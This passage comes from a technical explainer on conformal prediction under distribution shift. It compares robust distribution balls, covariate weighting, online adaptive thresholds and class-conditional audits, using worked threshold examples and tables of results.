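The developer finds the β for which this equals 90% and uses the corresponding threshold. Here β is 99.5% and the threshold is 9.0. This is higher than the 4.94 needed for a half-hard population. It is even higher than the 6.91 that is safe for any mix of the two groups, because the ball also includes populations in which the highest-scoring cases become more common within each group. For a shift to 30% hard cases, the ball gives a threshold of 5.95 instead of 3.80.

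In return, the guarantee does not require groups and holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift. If the true distance is at most ρ, coverage is at least 90%, apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. If the distance is larger, coverage falls gradually.

Choosing ρ is difficult without seeing future data. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the existing data for regions of the input space with poor coverage. The developer sets a minimum region size, say 10% of the data, finds the threshold that covers the worst region of at least that size, and derives ρ from that threshold. If the worst region were the hard group, the threshold would be 6.91. This method assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data. That is a reasonable starting point, but the developer can't check it in advance.

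### Separating the observable part of a shift

The ball treats all shifts alike, although unlabelled target cases can reveal a change in the inputs. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2025) weight the calibration data for covariate shift and use a ball only for conditional shift, meaning changes in the labels given the inputs. Suppose unlabelled cases show that half of the new population is hard, and the developer allows a conditional shift of 0.01 on the chi-squared scale. The target level rises from 90% to 93.5%, and the weighted threshold is 6.2 instead of 9.0.

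Coverage is at least 90% if the weights are exact and the allowance is large enough. Errors in the weights lower coverage, although a doubly robust version reduces the loss. Ai and Ren recommend choosing the allowance by using a small labelled sample from the target population, or by trying several values and seeing how fast the sets grow.

In simulations with 50 input features, weighting alone covered less than the intended 90%. Using a single ball around the whole distribution covered too much and often gave infinite intervals, while the combined method came close to 90% when its allowance matched the true conditional shift. Ai and Ren found the same pattern when they predicted incomes in South Dakota with a model trained on New York data. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single ball, because they set its radius by adding an estimate of the covariate shift to the allowance instead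 of searching for poorly covered regions.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

If true labels arrive soon after each prediction, the developer can correct the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value α_t and update it after every case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next threshold is the 1 − α_(t+1) quantile of the calibration scores. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger, while a success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

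The long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. If α_t falls to zero or below, the set contains every label and can't miss, so α_t soon rises again. A similar limit at the top keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ, so the total excess of misses can't keep growing. With these settings, the average miss rate over T cases is within 181 / T of 10%, so it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point only after 18,100 cases.

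Adaptation is usually faster than this worst case. If half of the running example's cases become hard, α_t has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.026, and removing nine tenths of the excess misses takes roughly 240 labelled cases on average. A larger step size speeds this up but makes the sets fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, a fixed α failed to maintain coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the variation expected by chance. They chose the four stocks shown in the main results because the fixed method failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

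The long-run guarantee is an average over time, so it doesn't protect individual groups. At the half-hard mix, the method settles near a threshold of 4.94, which covers only 80.7% of hard cases. It can also make up for low coverage in one month with larger sets in the next. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets are built from past errors but leaves the update of α_t unchanged, so the same long-run guarantee holds.

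### When the groups are the labels

A developer may want 90% coverage for every disease or every type of object. The groups are then the labels themselves, and each can have its own threshold. The group of a new case doesn't need to be known, because the procedure checks every candidate label against that label's threshold. Under pure label shift, this works however the label frequencies change, and needs no weights.

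In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the inputs for each label change too. They applied thresholds from one setting to another, with a coverage target of 90%. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a single threshold and the second is for a threshold per label.

| Shift | Overall coverage | Worst label's coverage | Average set size |
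|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1%, 88.1% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| Human actions, different dataset | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
| Household objects, clip art to photographs | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Many objects, sketches to photographs | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |

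Overall coverage could be high while some labels were poorly covered. On household objects, it was 98.1% overall but only 19.2% for the worst label. Separate thresholds usually raised the worst label's coverage, but never to 90%. In the last row, they nearly tripled the set size, and average coverage of the weakest tenth of labels fell from 86.9% to 78.0%.

Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled target data can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a disease appears in sharp X-rays, where its scores are low, and it is unclear whether it also appears in blurred ones, where its scores are high. Two target populations can contain exactly the same images but differ in whether some of the blurred ones show the disease. A method without target labels must treat both populations alike. To guarantee coverage in the population where blurred images do show the disease, it has to add the disease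 to many sets for blurred images, even though these additions are unnecessary in the other population. Without target labels, a method can still guarantee coverage by including every label in every set, but it can't guarantee coverage with small sets. An assumption such as covariate shift or label shift can remove the ambiguity, if it is true.

The alternative is a labelled sample from the target population, which Han and colleagues call an audit. They sort the true-label scores within each class and choose a threshold for each, so that with 95% confidence the thresholds cover 90% of every class at once. With 60 classes, each class needs at least 74 labelled cases for every threshold to be finite. If a class makes up 1% of the population, the developer would have to label about 7,400 random cases to find 74 of its members. Beyond that minimum, the number of cases needed per class is proportional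 to log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the acceptable error in the thresholds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

Thresholds set from a small audit can perform worse than thresholds from the original data. On the human-action data with new people, ordinary thresholds from 19 target labels per class gave 75.7% coverage for the weakest tenth of classes, while thresholds from the original data gave 79.3% with smaller sets. The target labels became the better choice at about 42 per class. With 79 labels per class, the version with 95% confidence gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds, and with 149 it gave sets 2.25 times as large.

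### Choosing between the methods

Recording the group of each new case is very useful when the groups are stable. In the running example, it lowers the routine threshold from 6.91 to 2.30 and still gives 90% coverage in both groups at any mix. The other methods make sense when the groups are unknown or the cases within them may change, but they require other information or give a weaker guarantee.

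| Method | What the developer must know | What it guarantees | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | The group of every case | 90% in every group, at any mix | Large only for hard groups |
| One highest threshold | The groups of the calibration cases | At least 90% in every group, at any mix | Large for everyone |
| Quantile regression (Gibbs and colleagues) | The groups or shifts to protect | 90% for each of them | Can grow as the list gets longer |
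| Stochastic grouping | No groups | 90% on average, without a shift | Smaller than ordinary sets in tests |
| Ball of distributions | A limit on the total shift | Close to 90% anywhere in the ball | Often very large |
| Weights and a ball | Target inputs and a limit on conditional shift | About 90%, if the weights are good | Usually smaller than with a ball alone |
| Online adjustment | The true label after each prediction | 90% as a long-run average | Varies with recent misses |
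| Target audit | Labelled target cases from every class | 90% in every class, with high confidence | Large until there are many labels |
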